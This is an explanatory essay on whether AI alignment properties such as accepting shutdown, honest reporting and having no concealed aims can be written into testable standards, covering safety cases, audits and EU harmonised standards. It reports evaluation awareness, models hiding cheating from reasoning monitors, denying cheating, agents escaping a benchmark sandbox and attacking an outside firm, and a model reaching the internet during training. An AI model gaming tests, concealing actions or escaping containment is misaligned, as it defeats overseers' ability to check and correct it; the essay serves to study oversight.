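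The models of 2026 are good at recognising when they are being tested. The AI publication Transformer describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well in order to pass. OpenAI tracks a related behaviour called verbalised metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. Anthropic published a report in March on evaluation awareness in its Claude Opus 4.6, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

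Recognition undermines the 3/n rule in a way that a few lines of arithmetic make clear. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the tests and always stops obediently when it does. Only (1 − r)n of the runs then carry any information about its behaviour in real use, and the bound for real use is

3 / ((1 − r)n).

If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests (r = 90 per cent), 300 clean runs give a bound of 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If it recognises every test, they give no bound. The laboratory does not know r. It can count the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test, but the model may recognise other tests without mentioning it.

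One comparison suggests that a model can improve much more on a staged test than in ordinary work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment of a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a trap that imitated the conditions of the incident. The rate of misbehaviour in the trap fell from 55.4 per cent for its earlier Sol model to zero for GPT-6 Astra. But a critical LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that in realistic work environments the newer model misbehaved only two to three times less often. One possible explanation is that Astra recognised the trap as a test. Another is that training fixed the particular behaviour seen in July and did less for everything else. In either case, Astra would have scored perfectly on a standard that tested only with the trap. Six days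 after releasing the model, OpenAI revised its safety document to clarify, among other things, which evaluations it had built after training. A standard would have to require the same information, because a model may have learned to pass a test that existed during its training.

Pellworth could partly get round the problem of the agent recognising tests by holding stop drills, which pause the agent at random moments of its real work. The agent cannot tell that it is being tested, because each drill is an ordinary pause. If Pellworth ran one drill a day for 300 days and the agent stopped every time, the results would give an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate. But Pellworth will probably have updated the agent several times by then, so the drills would not all have tested the same version. Drills also sample everyday pauses. They do not cover the rare occasions when a great deal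 depends on the agent stopping, some of which, such as a permanent shutdown, are hard to rehearse.

Correction is harder to test than shutdown. A laboratory can check whether a model stops when told to, but retraining a model to remove a fault may remove only the visible signs of the fault. Vaid recounts a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's output part of the training reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. A laboratory that checked the retrained model by reading its reasoning would have passed a model that still cheated.

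### Having no concealed aims

The last draft is the shortest:

> The model shall have no aim that it conceals from its developer or its users.

The clause fails before a committee can get to measurement, because there is no agreed way to decide what counts as an aim of a model. When Pellworth's agent recorded "paused" and paid the suppliers through the second connection, one engineer might have called that a concealed aim and another a badly designed reward combined with a faulty log, even if both accepted every recorded fact. The word "no" makes the clause harder to define because it extends the clause to aims that nobody has thought of.

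Researchers have not agreed on what "alignment" should cover either. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, classified 281 papers on language processing by what each tried to align a model to do. Their most frequent label was "underspecified", for papers whose abstracts did not make the target clear. The full papers may be more precise, but a standards committee would not find a settled definition to borrow in this literature.

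A committee could instead require something observable, and honest reporting is the most promising candidate. The clause might require an agent to admit a prohibited action in at least 99 per cent of cases where the laboratory has established that the agent took it and asks about it. This specifies a property, a procedure and a threshold. Current models would probably fail. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. The laboratory would have to separate lies from misunderstandings, because models sometimes described the action as allowed, and AISI thinks some of them may have misread the rules. The clause would be worth having, but it would cover only prohibited actions that the laboratory has already found, and a concealed aim is most worrying when nobody has found anything.

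The model's written reasoning can also provide evidence of cheating. MIRI cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which models wrote an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of cheating episodes. AISI tested other models on other tasks and found that they often did not reason about their cheating at all, though some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead with it. The absence of such reasoning therefore does little to show that a model didn't cheat.

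Researchers can also look inside the model. In one experiment, Vaid used a small open model to train a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission, agents with an accepted cheat in the record scored 0.49, against 0.35 for agents who saw the same cheat without a label. The confidence intervals overlap, so the measurement is coarse. A more important limit for a standard is that a probe needs training examples. Vaid knew what permission to cheat was and could produce examples of it, but there are none for an unknown aim.

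Laboratories could at least calibrate a test method on models with known faults, as they check scales with known weights. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model that might be suitable, a large one that learned to cheat after Anthropic trained it on many tasks that rewarded cheating. According to Faisal, Anthropic's research found that the cheating in models trained this way generalised to more serious misbehaviour. If laboratories received a set of such models mixed with ordinary ones, a committee could measure how often each laboratory identified the faulty ones. This would give a detection rate for deliberately introduced faults, which might be much higher than the rate for faults that arise by accident in a more capable model.

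### General methods and sector thresholds

Bisconti and Galisai propose to address the threshold problem by putting only the methods in standards that cover all AI and setting the pass marks in separate profiles for each sector. A general standard might describe how to measure robustness, and a profile for clinical decision support would set the minimum share of sick patients that a triage system has to identify. A profile for railways could use the same tests with different limits. Tamponi and colleagues recommend a similar division, with a shared repository of test methods that committees can update faster than a standard.

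Bisconti and Galisai propose a two-stage protocol to check whether a measured property is stable. A laboratory first fixes every setting it can and takes a baseline measurement. It then varies the conditions in controlled ways to imitate real use and reports how much the property changes.

The robustness clause fits this plan closely. The general standard would hold the procedure, the hospital-payments profile would replace the arbitrary two points with a number that people in the trade had debated, and the controlled variation would show whether the result holds on a different machine. The plan also helps with permissions. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require libraries of stressful scenarios, which committees would update as new threats appear, and Vaid's accepted cheat belongs in one. The library would always lag behind new threats, but later tests would include each one discovered.

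The plan helps less with shutdown. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them can show zero failures even when the laboratory changes the machine, the wording and the order of tasks. The laboratory would then report a reproducible result that does not hold in real use, and agreement between laboratories would make people more confident in it. The protocol would help only if the controlled variations included how much the situation resembles a test, which laboratories would need some way to measure. For concealed aims, there is not yet any measurement whose stability laboratories could check.

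Sector profiles also rely on a system belonging to a sector. Pellworth's agent does, but the general-purpose model inside it may also write software, answer patients' questions and run other companies' agents. The agent's tendency to ignore a stop instruction comes at least partly from the model's training, which Pellworth did not do. A hospital-payments committee can set a limit for Pellworth, but it has no obvious authority over the model's developer, which has no sector committee of its own. For cases where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm, which is sensible but replaces the threshold with a procedure.

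Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are less hopeful that committees will set the numbers. They argue that European standards bodies usually avoid hard value questions, and they expect the coming European standard on accuracy and robustness to help companies follow a procedure while leaving the difficult choices to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the law. Their criticism applies most strongly to the robustness clause, because fraud and false alarms harm different people. It also applies to permissions, because in a count of violations, opening the wrong folder weighs the same as deleting a colleague's work. It applies less to shutdown, where the parties mostly want the same thing but lack a way to check it, so even a committee willing to make value choices would not know how to write the measurement procedure.

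### Whether alignment belongs in a safety standard

Some safety engineers would object to writing alignment properties as testable requirements. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that alignment is a system requirement and that AI developers have confused it with a safety requirement. A system requirement states what a system's makers want it to do. A safety requirement limits the harm the system can cause, including harm it causes while doing exactly what they wanted. In Khlaaf's view, developers who equate the two can declare a system safe because it does what they intended.

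Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car shall move into the appropriate lane for the next turn. The safety requirement is that it shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The safety requirement includes a numerical limit and does not refer to the car's task. To find such requirements, engineers first describe the conditions in which the system should work, which Khlaaf calls its operational design domain, and then look for hazards under those conditions. Khlaaf adds that general models have no such description, and that their many possible uses make their risks intractable to evaluate.

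Two of the four clauses improve when a committee rewrites them this way. The robustness clause could limit the money a hospital may lose when its invoices are badly scanned, rather than the number of frauds missed. The permissions clause could become "no payment shall reach an account that a named manager has not approved". Pellworth can enforce this rule in its gateway and test it without knowing how the model behaves in teams.

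The shutdown clause hardly needs rewriting, because the same clause serves both safety and alignment. A stop function reduces harm whatever the system's goal, so it is a safety function by Khlaaf's definitions. People who work on alignment also regard getting a system to accept shutdown as one of their central problems.

Khlaaf's distinction is most persuasive when applied to concealed aims, but even there it is incomplete. On this view, a committee should replace the clause with a list of the harms that a hidden aim could lead to. That works as long as a barrier outside the model, like the payment gateway, can prevent the harm. It works less well for an agent that writes software or advises doctors, because no gateway can separate good code from subtly bad code, and the evidence of safety comes largely from watching how the agent behaves in tests. A laboratory that signs such a test report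 is assuming that recognising the test was not the only reason the model behaved well. The safety results depend on that assumption even if the committee leaves it out of its requirements.

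## Process requirements, safety cases and audits

If a committee cannot write a reliable test of whether an AI system accepts shutdown or reports honestly, it can still set requirements for the company that builds the system. For example, a standard could say, "The provider shall keep a record of every tool the agent uses, in a form that the agent cannot alter." An auditor visiting Pellworth, the imaginary seller of invoice agents, could check this in an afternoon by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to change an entry.

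Bisconti and Galisai want standards to impose many duties of this kind. A provider would trace each hazard to a control, and each control to the test that supports it. A team from outside the development group would attack the system. The provider would also decide in advance which changes require a new assessment. Finally, it would publish a list of the functions and interactions it has not yet tested, with a schedule for testing them. That list could be useful for alignment. If Pellworth has never tested whether its agent ignores a stop instruction when the agent has a reason to, Pellworth would have to disclose this and schedule the test.

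Meeting these duties does not show how the agent will behave, so they are worth imposing only if good procedures tend to produce safe systems. Safety engineers have relied on that assumption for decades with ordinary software, including in the standard best known for its numbers.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, starts from the harm that engineers want to prevent. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would rise dangerously once every ten years, and the owner and regulator accept one rupture in 5,000 years. The relief system has to make a rupture 500 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in 500 times the reactor needs it. This requirement puts the system in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels.

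| Level | Protection that acts on demand: chance of failure when needed | Protection in continuous use: one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

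The engineers then have to show that their hardware meets the target. Suppose a relief valve develops a hidden fault at a rate of λ per hour, and technicians test it every T hours. A fault will go unnoticed for half that interval on average, so the chance that the valve is out of action when the pressure rises is roughly

λT / 2.

With λ = 0.0000004 and one test a year (T = 8,760), the result is 0.00175, or about one failure in 570 demands, so the valve passes.

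The value of λ comes from records of similar valves wearing out, but software does not wear out. Khlaaf's example is a program in which two parts wrongly use the same variable at the same moment. The program may fail whenever this happens, and only a design change removes the fault. Engineers call such failures systematic rather than random, and Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety as if the failures were random.

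For software, IEC 61508 mainly lists the development techniques suitable for each safety integrity level. At level 4, the strictest, it highly recommends formal methods, which describe the program mathematically, and a company that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission. A program can therefore be part of a level 4 system because its developers followed a strict process, even if nobody has measured its failure rate. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2, 3 and 4.

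Learned systems fit this process badly because it assumes that engineers write a specification, design a program from it and can trace a hazard to particular lines of code. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, so reviewers who read the training program line by line learn little about what the finished model will do. Khlaaf adds that hardware techniques are designed to find defects in individual parts and miss failures that arise from the system as a whole. She recommends system-level methods instead, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E.

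Testing cannot easily fill the gap. By the 3/n rule, a laboratory would need 300 million hours of operation without a failure to support the most lenient figure at level 4. That is about 34,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 1,000 copies running in parallel.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

Makers of driverless cars faced this problem before makers of AI agents did. UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It does not prescribe sensors, a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

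A manufacturer could satisfy such a requirement with a weak argument, so UL 4600 lists many things the argument has to consider, such as worn lane markings, dirty sensors, poor maintenance and pedestrians who break the rules. The standard grades each item by how freely a company may leave it out. It also requires the company to collect data from cars on the road that could prove its claims wrong. If the argument assumes that the car fails to detect a pedestrian no more than once in a given number of miles, the company has to keep counting those failures after the car goes on sale. An assessor independent of the developers reviews the safety case.

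An auditor can easily verify that a safety case exists and covers every prompt in UL 4600, but must judge whether it is convincing, and two assessors may disagree. This reliance on judgement makes assessments less consistent than laboratory tests, but it lets the standard cover designs that nobody has thought of yet.

### A safety case for an invoice agent

Pellworth wants to convince a hospital that its agent is safe enough to pay suppliers. It claims that, over the next year, the current version is unlikely to send more than €50,000 to anyone who is not a genuine supplier. The argument has four steps.

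| Step in the argument | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can move money only through the payment gateway. | The bank's list of systems with access to the account; an outside team searched for another route for two weeks and found none | Someone may add a connection after the search |
| 2. The gateway pays only accounts that a manager has approved. | It blocked all 3,000 test payments to other accounts | The result covers only the current version of the gateway |
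| 3. Managers approve only genuine suppliers. | In a trial, they rejected 49 of 50 false ones | In the trial they read the original documents, but at work they read the agent's summary |
| 4. If a false supplier gets through, the loss stays small. | A new account can receive at most €10,000 a day, and accountants check payments every three days | One fraud can cost €30,000, so two in a year would break the limit |

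Step 3 is the weakest because the managers decide based on what the agent tells them. Steps 1 and 2 hold whatever the agent is trying to achieve, because the gateway is ordinary software that the agent cannot change. If training rewarded the agent for clearing invoices quickly, it may have learned to leave doubts out of its summaries. The trial would not have revealed this, because the managers in it never saw a summary.

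Step 3 of the safety case depends on the agent's alignment, although the case never uses that word. Proving that the summaries are honest is difficult, so Pellworth would do better to send managers the original documents and have someone telephone each new supplier on a number from an independent source. The safety case is useful here because it shows Pellworth which part of its system relies on the agent's honesty, so the company can redesign that part.

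AI developers have begun to write arguments of this kind about their own models, and outsiders have begun to challenge them. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low, mainly because the model could not easily do the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recounts.

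In its original review, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, found that the survey offered little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found a gap in the argument, because a model might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have missed this disagreement. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report to rely on, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

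### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that companies should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

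OpenAI's training safety guidelines include several procedures that a committee could easily turn into "shall" clauses. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to answer the report. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

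OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, made safety cases part of a process that runs from training to release. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use the model, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, the part of the safety case for which good tests are hardest to find.

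An incident in September shows what a challenger might look for in such a case. A model in training exploited a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide to give the instruction, which seems to have caused most of the delay in September. OpenAI has partly addressed that delay by making jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

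The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers to turn practices like these into more general best practice, which could later inform formal standards. The institute does not want to make this best practice compulsory.

### Whether management-system standards change outcomes

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, was published in December 2023, so there has been little time for a long-term study of its effects. ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO 14001, for environmental management, are built on the same model and are much older. ISO 14001 does not limit how much a factory may pollute, just as ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit how often an AI system may fail.

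*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far more likely to stay in business afterwards. Among the companies that survived, adopters' sales and employment each grew by roughly a tenth more than those of the comparison group. Adopters' injury rates fell only slightly, and their total cost of injuries did not fall. Matching cannot rule out that well-run companies are more likely both to seek a certificate and to grow.

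The outcome that matters for ISO 14001 is closer to safety, because pollution mostly harms people outside the company. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined about 3,700 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They first modelled which facilities were likely to seek certification, because cleaner ones might have been more likely to volunteer. Certified facilities still spent about 7 per cent less time in breach of the rules. In a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, *Covenants with Weak Swords*, certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others did.

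*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) combines a survey of certified American facilities with data on their environmental performance. Facilities that had built the standard into their daily work performed better than those that had done little more than pass the audit. Both groups had the same certificate, so a customer could not have told them apart. The sample was smaller, and implementation was self-reported.

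Together, these studies suggest that management-system standards have a real but modest effect on average, and that the effect varies greatly between companies that apply them in practice and those that only display their certification. The effect may well be smaller for AI alignment. A factory manager can measure chimney emissions to see whether a new procedure has reduced them, and a government inspector can repeat the measurement. Pellworth has no comparable way to measure whether its agent would resist a stop instruction.

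### Records and paperwork

The best argument for process requirements is that they produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. This is part of the reasoning behind SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how the law lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, so that government bodies can check their claims. The paper presents this as a way to act before anyone knows what the right rules are.

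Records also make it easier to hold someone responsible. If Pellworth's agent pays a fraudster, the hospital may struggle to prove that the model was unsafe, but it can much more easily prove that Pellworth promised to review the alerts every day and had not opened them for a month. OpenAI's guidelines also make a senior leader answerable for each safety case, with consequences in that person's performance review.

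Critics reply that companies can produce the documents without doing the work. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, which was finished in 2005. The next year a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and the case missed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a hot pipe. Most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

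Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different problem that would remain even if every company were sincere. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not usually state their claims about risk in a form that anyone can verify or refute. Cotra thinks that outside auditors could be valuable, but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

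The two sides often have different requirements in mind. A record that the agent cannot alter, or a dissenting report by another team, may reveal something Pellworth did not want to know, but a list of staff who attended a training course almost never will. Committees could favour requirements that can produce unwelcome findings, and could also insist on the word "shall", which makes a requirement mandatory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to risk as "informed" by standards including ISO 42001, which gives an auditor no specific requirement to check.

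### Who checks and who pays

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or an organisation meets a standard. Pellworth could check itself and sign a declaration, which is self-assessment. A hospital could send its own staff to inspect Pellworth before buying from it. Or Pellworth could hire a certification body, an outside company that examines its documents, visits to see whether people follow them and issues a certificate. A management-system certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

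Self-assessment is cheap, and the people who do it know the system best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. Certification brings in an outside body, but Pellworth chooses that body and pays its fee, so a certification body that is stricter than its competitors may lose customers. The certification body in turn pays an accreditation body, usually a national one, to confirm its competence. The hospital relies on the certificate but pays neither body directly.

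*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants in that group also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

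This is better evidence than the studies of certificates, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. It does not show how much each change contributed. A government could copy most of the changes for AI, but randomly assigning evaluators would make little difference when so few are qualified. Legislators have started to consider standards for AI auditors, as in AB 1405, a California bill that OpenAI supports.

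### What happened to European car emissions

An honest auditor can certify a misleading result if the test is poor. Until 2017, Europe measured the carbon dioxide from new cars on a laboratory cycle that took about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of about 34 kilometres an hour. Every manufacturer knew the cycle in advance, so engineers could tune the engine to it. The rules also allowed tricks such as testing an unusually light version of the car.

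The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official emissions figures with fuel records from more than a million cars in its series *From Laboratory to Road*. Cars emitted about 8 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39 per cent more in 2017. Over the same period, the average official figure for a new car fell by about 51 grams per kilometre, from about 170 to about 119. Adding the gap back gives road emissions of roughly 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a fall of about 19 grams.

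Much of this was legal. Volkswagen went further with another pollutant, nitrogen oxides. Its software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a diesel car was in a laboratory, and then turned up the emission controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million vehicles had the software. The software was discovered because researchers working with the ICCT had tested a few cars on the road with portable instruments.

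Both problems have a counterpart in AI. A developer that trains against a published benchmark is like an engineer tuning an engine to a known test cycle, and the scores can lose their meaning even if nobody intends to deceive. A model that detects a test and behaves better during it resembles the Volkswagen software, but this behaviour can arise without an engineer writing it, so there may be no code for investigators to find as there was in the cars.

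Europe responded with a more realistic laboratory cycle and with road tests for nitrogen oxides. The new cycle narrowed the carbon dioxide gap but did not close it. The European Commission found that petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted about 24 per cent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, and diesel cars about 18 per cent more. Plug-in hybrids emitted around three and a half times the official figure, largely because people charged them less often than the test assumed.

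### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest AI equivalent of a road test is letting outsiders watch how a company trains and uses its models. Until recently, few outsiders could do this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that external evaluators often had little time and limited access to models and information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a fixed period to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It argues that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features that are standard in older industries.

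Both Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access in autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and a place to work in its offices, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as employee-like. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

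| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR; SecureBio and Accenture with less access | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Internal tools, on terms close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | An agreed scope for each evaluator, in a secure space on site |
| Publishing | METR publishes its findings; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | Evaluators publish their findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
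| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially | Evaluators disclose conflicts and observe cool-off periods |

METR's access at Anthropic looks broader, while OpenAI has spread the work over more organisations. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

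In the earlier dispute over the survey of 16 staff, anyone could judge from the numbers whether METR's criticism was fair. Readers of the October assessment have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. A standards committee would struggle to learn from such a report because it could not see which measurements had been useful.

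METR has nonetheless published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in July, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has too few staff, Gyges argues, and close social ties to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed such ties, and has also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company employees. The rules for accountants would probably disqualify some of its staff from auditing Anthropic. METR also has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. The November review weakens the suggestion that METR cannot criticise Anthropic, but Anthropic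 can still withdraw METR's authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal powers and do not need the bank's permission to stay.

A government could check AI systems itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI in the United States, suggests this might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five companies to assess. But the government's evaluators would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Under the framework, they could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline.

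## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A voluntary standard gains legal force when a law, a contract or a court attaches consequences to following it. The European Union has the most developed system for this.

Most of that system would not apply to Pellworth's invoice agent, because the AI Act sets detailed product requirements only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents by the rules that apply to them, and in their classification an agent that pays invoices becomes high-risk only if it also judges people's creditworthiness. If Pellworth launched a second agent to rank applicants for nursing jobs, that agent would be high-risk.

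### From the AI Act to the Official Journal

The process starts with the law's essential requirements, which state a result to achieve or a hazard to deal with but not how to do it. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain them for high-risk AI. Article 14, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use. Pellworth may meet Article 14 however it likes, but must show that its method works.

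The European Commission then asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that supply the details. It adopted its first request, M/593, in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025 with M/613, which follows the adopted text. This second request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects and asks for test methods and objectively verifiable criteria "where applicable". On accuracy, it tells the drafters to require companies to select, declare and measure their own metrics and levels. Committees that leave thresholds to companies are therefore partly doing what the Commission asked, although the request also calls for metrics specific to certain systems where justified.

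JTC 21 drafts the standards. European Commission officials attend its meetings as counsellors but do not take part in the drafting, according to the Commission's FAQ. JTC 21 may build on an ISO or IEC standard only if that standard is compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions.

Every harmonised standard has an annex, Annex Z, that matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law. The annex must also list the relevant requirements that the standard does not cover. A clause that only points to another standard does not count by itself as covering a legal requirement. These rules make it harder for a committee to pass off a vague paragraph as compliance with a whole article.

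Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first published standard for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Its citation in the Official Journal created the presumption of conformity.

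### What EN 18286 requires

The version that national bodies voted on in the winter of 2025–26, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, shows what Pellworth would have to do for its hiring agent. It first identifies every legal requirement that applies. Then, for each essential requirement, it chooses how to comply:

- a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal;
- a common specification, which the Commission can adopt itself;
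- another standard;
- a technical solution of its own.

If Pellworth picks either of the last two options, it must justify the choice and record objective evidence that the result meets the law. In December 2026 it would have to do this for human oversight and most other subjects, because the standards on those subjects are still drafts.

Pellworth must also make a specific role responsible for approving risk control measures. It may outsource work such as testing, but remains responsible for it. After launch, it must monitor the agent and report serious incidents. If the agent turns out not to comply, Pellworth must inform those concerned, including the authorities where applicable, correct the fault, and check whether its other products have it too.

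Some of the draft's more demanding ideas are optional. It recommends that companies consult the people their systems might harm, but does so in an annex with no requirements. It also says that a company "can" set up a confidential channel for staff to report concerns.

EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft copies its clause on documenting corrective action word for word. However, the Commission did not accept 42001 as a substitute, because its goals and definitions do not match the Act's. According to Nannini and colleagues, the main difference is that a company manages risk to itself under 42001 and risk to people outside it under EN 18286.

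The definitions support this reading. In CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which reproduces the opening clauses of the draft, "harm" means injury, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. "Quality" means compliance with the law, whereas in ISO 9001 it includes what customers expect. The meanings of "quality" differ because the AI Act is a product-safety law, which protects anyone a product might hurt, including people who are not Pellworth's customers, such as a rejected nurse.

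Nannini and colleagues draw the contrast a little too sharply, since 42001 also requires a company to consider the consequences for individuals and societies, though the company sets its own criteria. Suppose the hiring agent marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. Under 42001, Pellworth could judge this acceptable and keep its certificate unless a law or contract forbade it, whereas EN 18286 requires Pellworth to start from anti-discrimination law. EN 18286 still doesn't specify how many good applicants the agent may wrongly reject.

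### What the presumption protects against

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. If Pellworth has followed EN 18286 and an authority questions its quality management system, the authority has to show that the system falls short of the law. Without the standard, Pellworth would have to prove that it complies. The shift helps a small company that cannot afford a long argument about what a broadly worded article means.

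The protection covers only what the annex lists. In the draft, EN 18286 covers the elements that Article 17 requires in a quality management system. It covers the element on risk management only if the company's risk management also complies with Article 9, and it does not cover Article 17(2), on adapting the system to the size of the company. The standard creates no presumption that the hiring agent ranks applicants accurately or that anyone can oversee the agent.

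The legal basis is also less clear than the annex suggests. M/613 describes the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17. The Commission's decision to cite the standard suggests that it sees no problem with this, though a court could be asked to settle the question.

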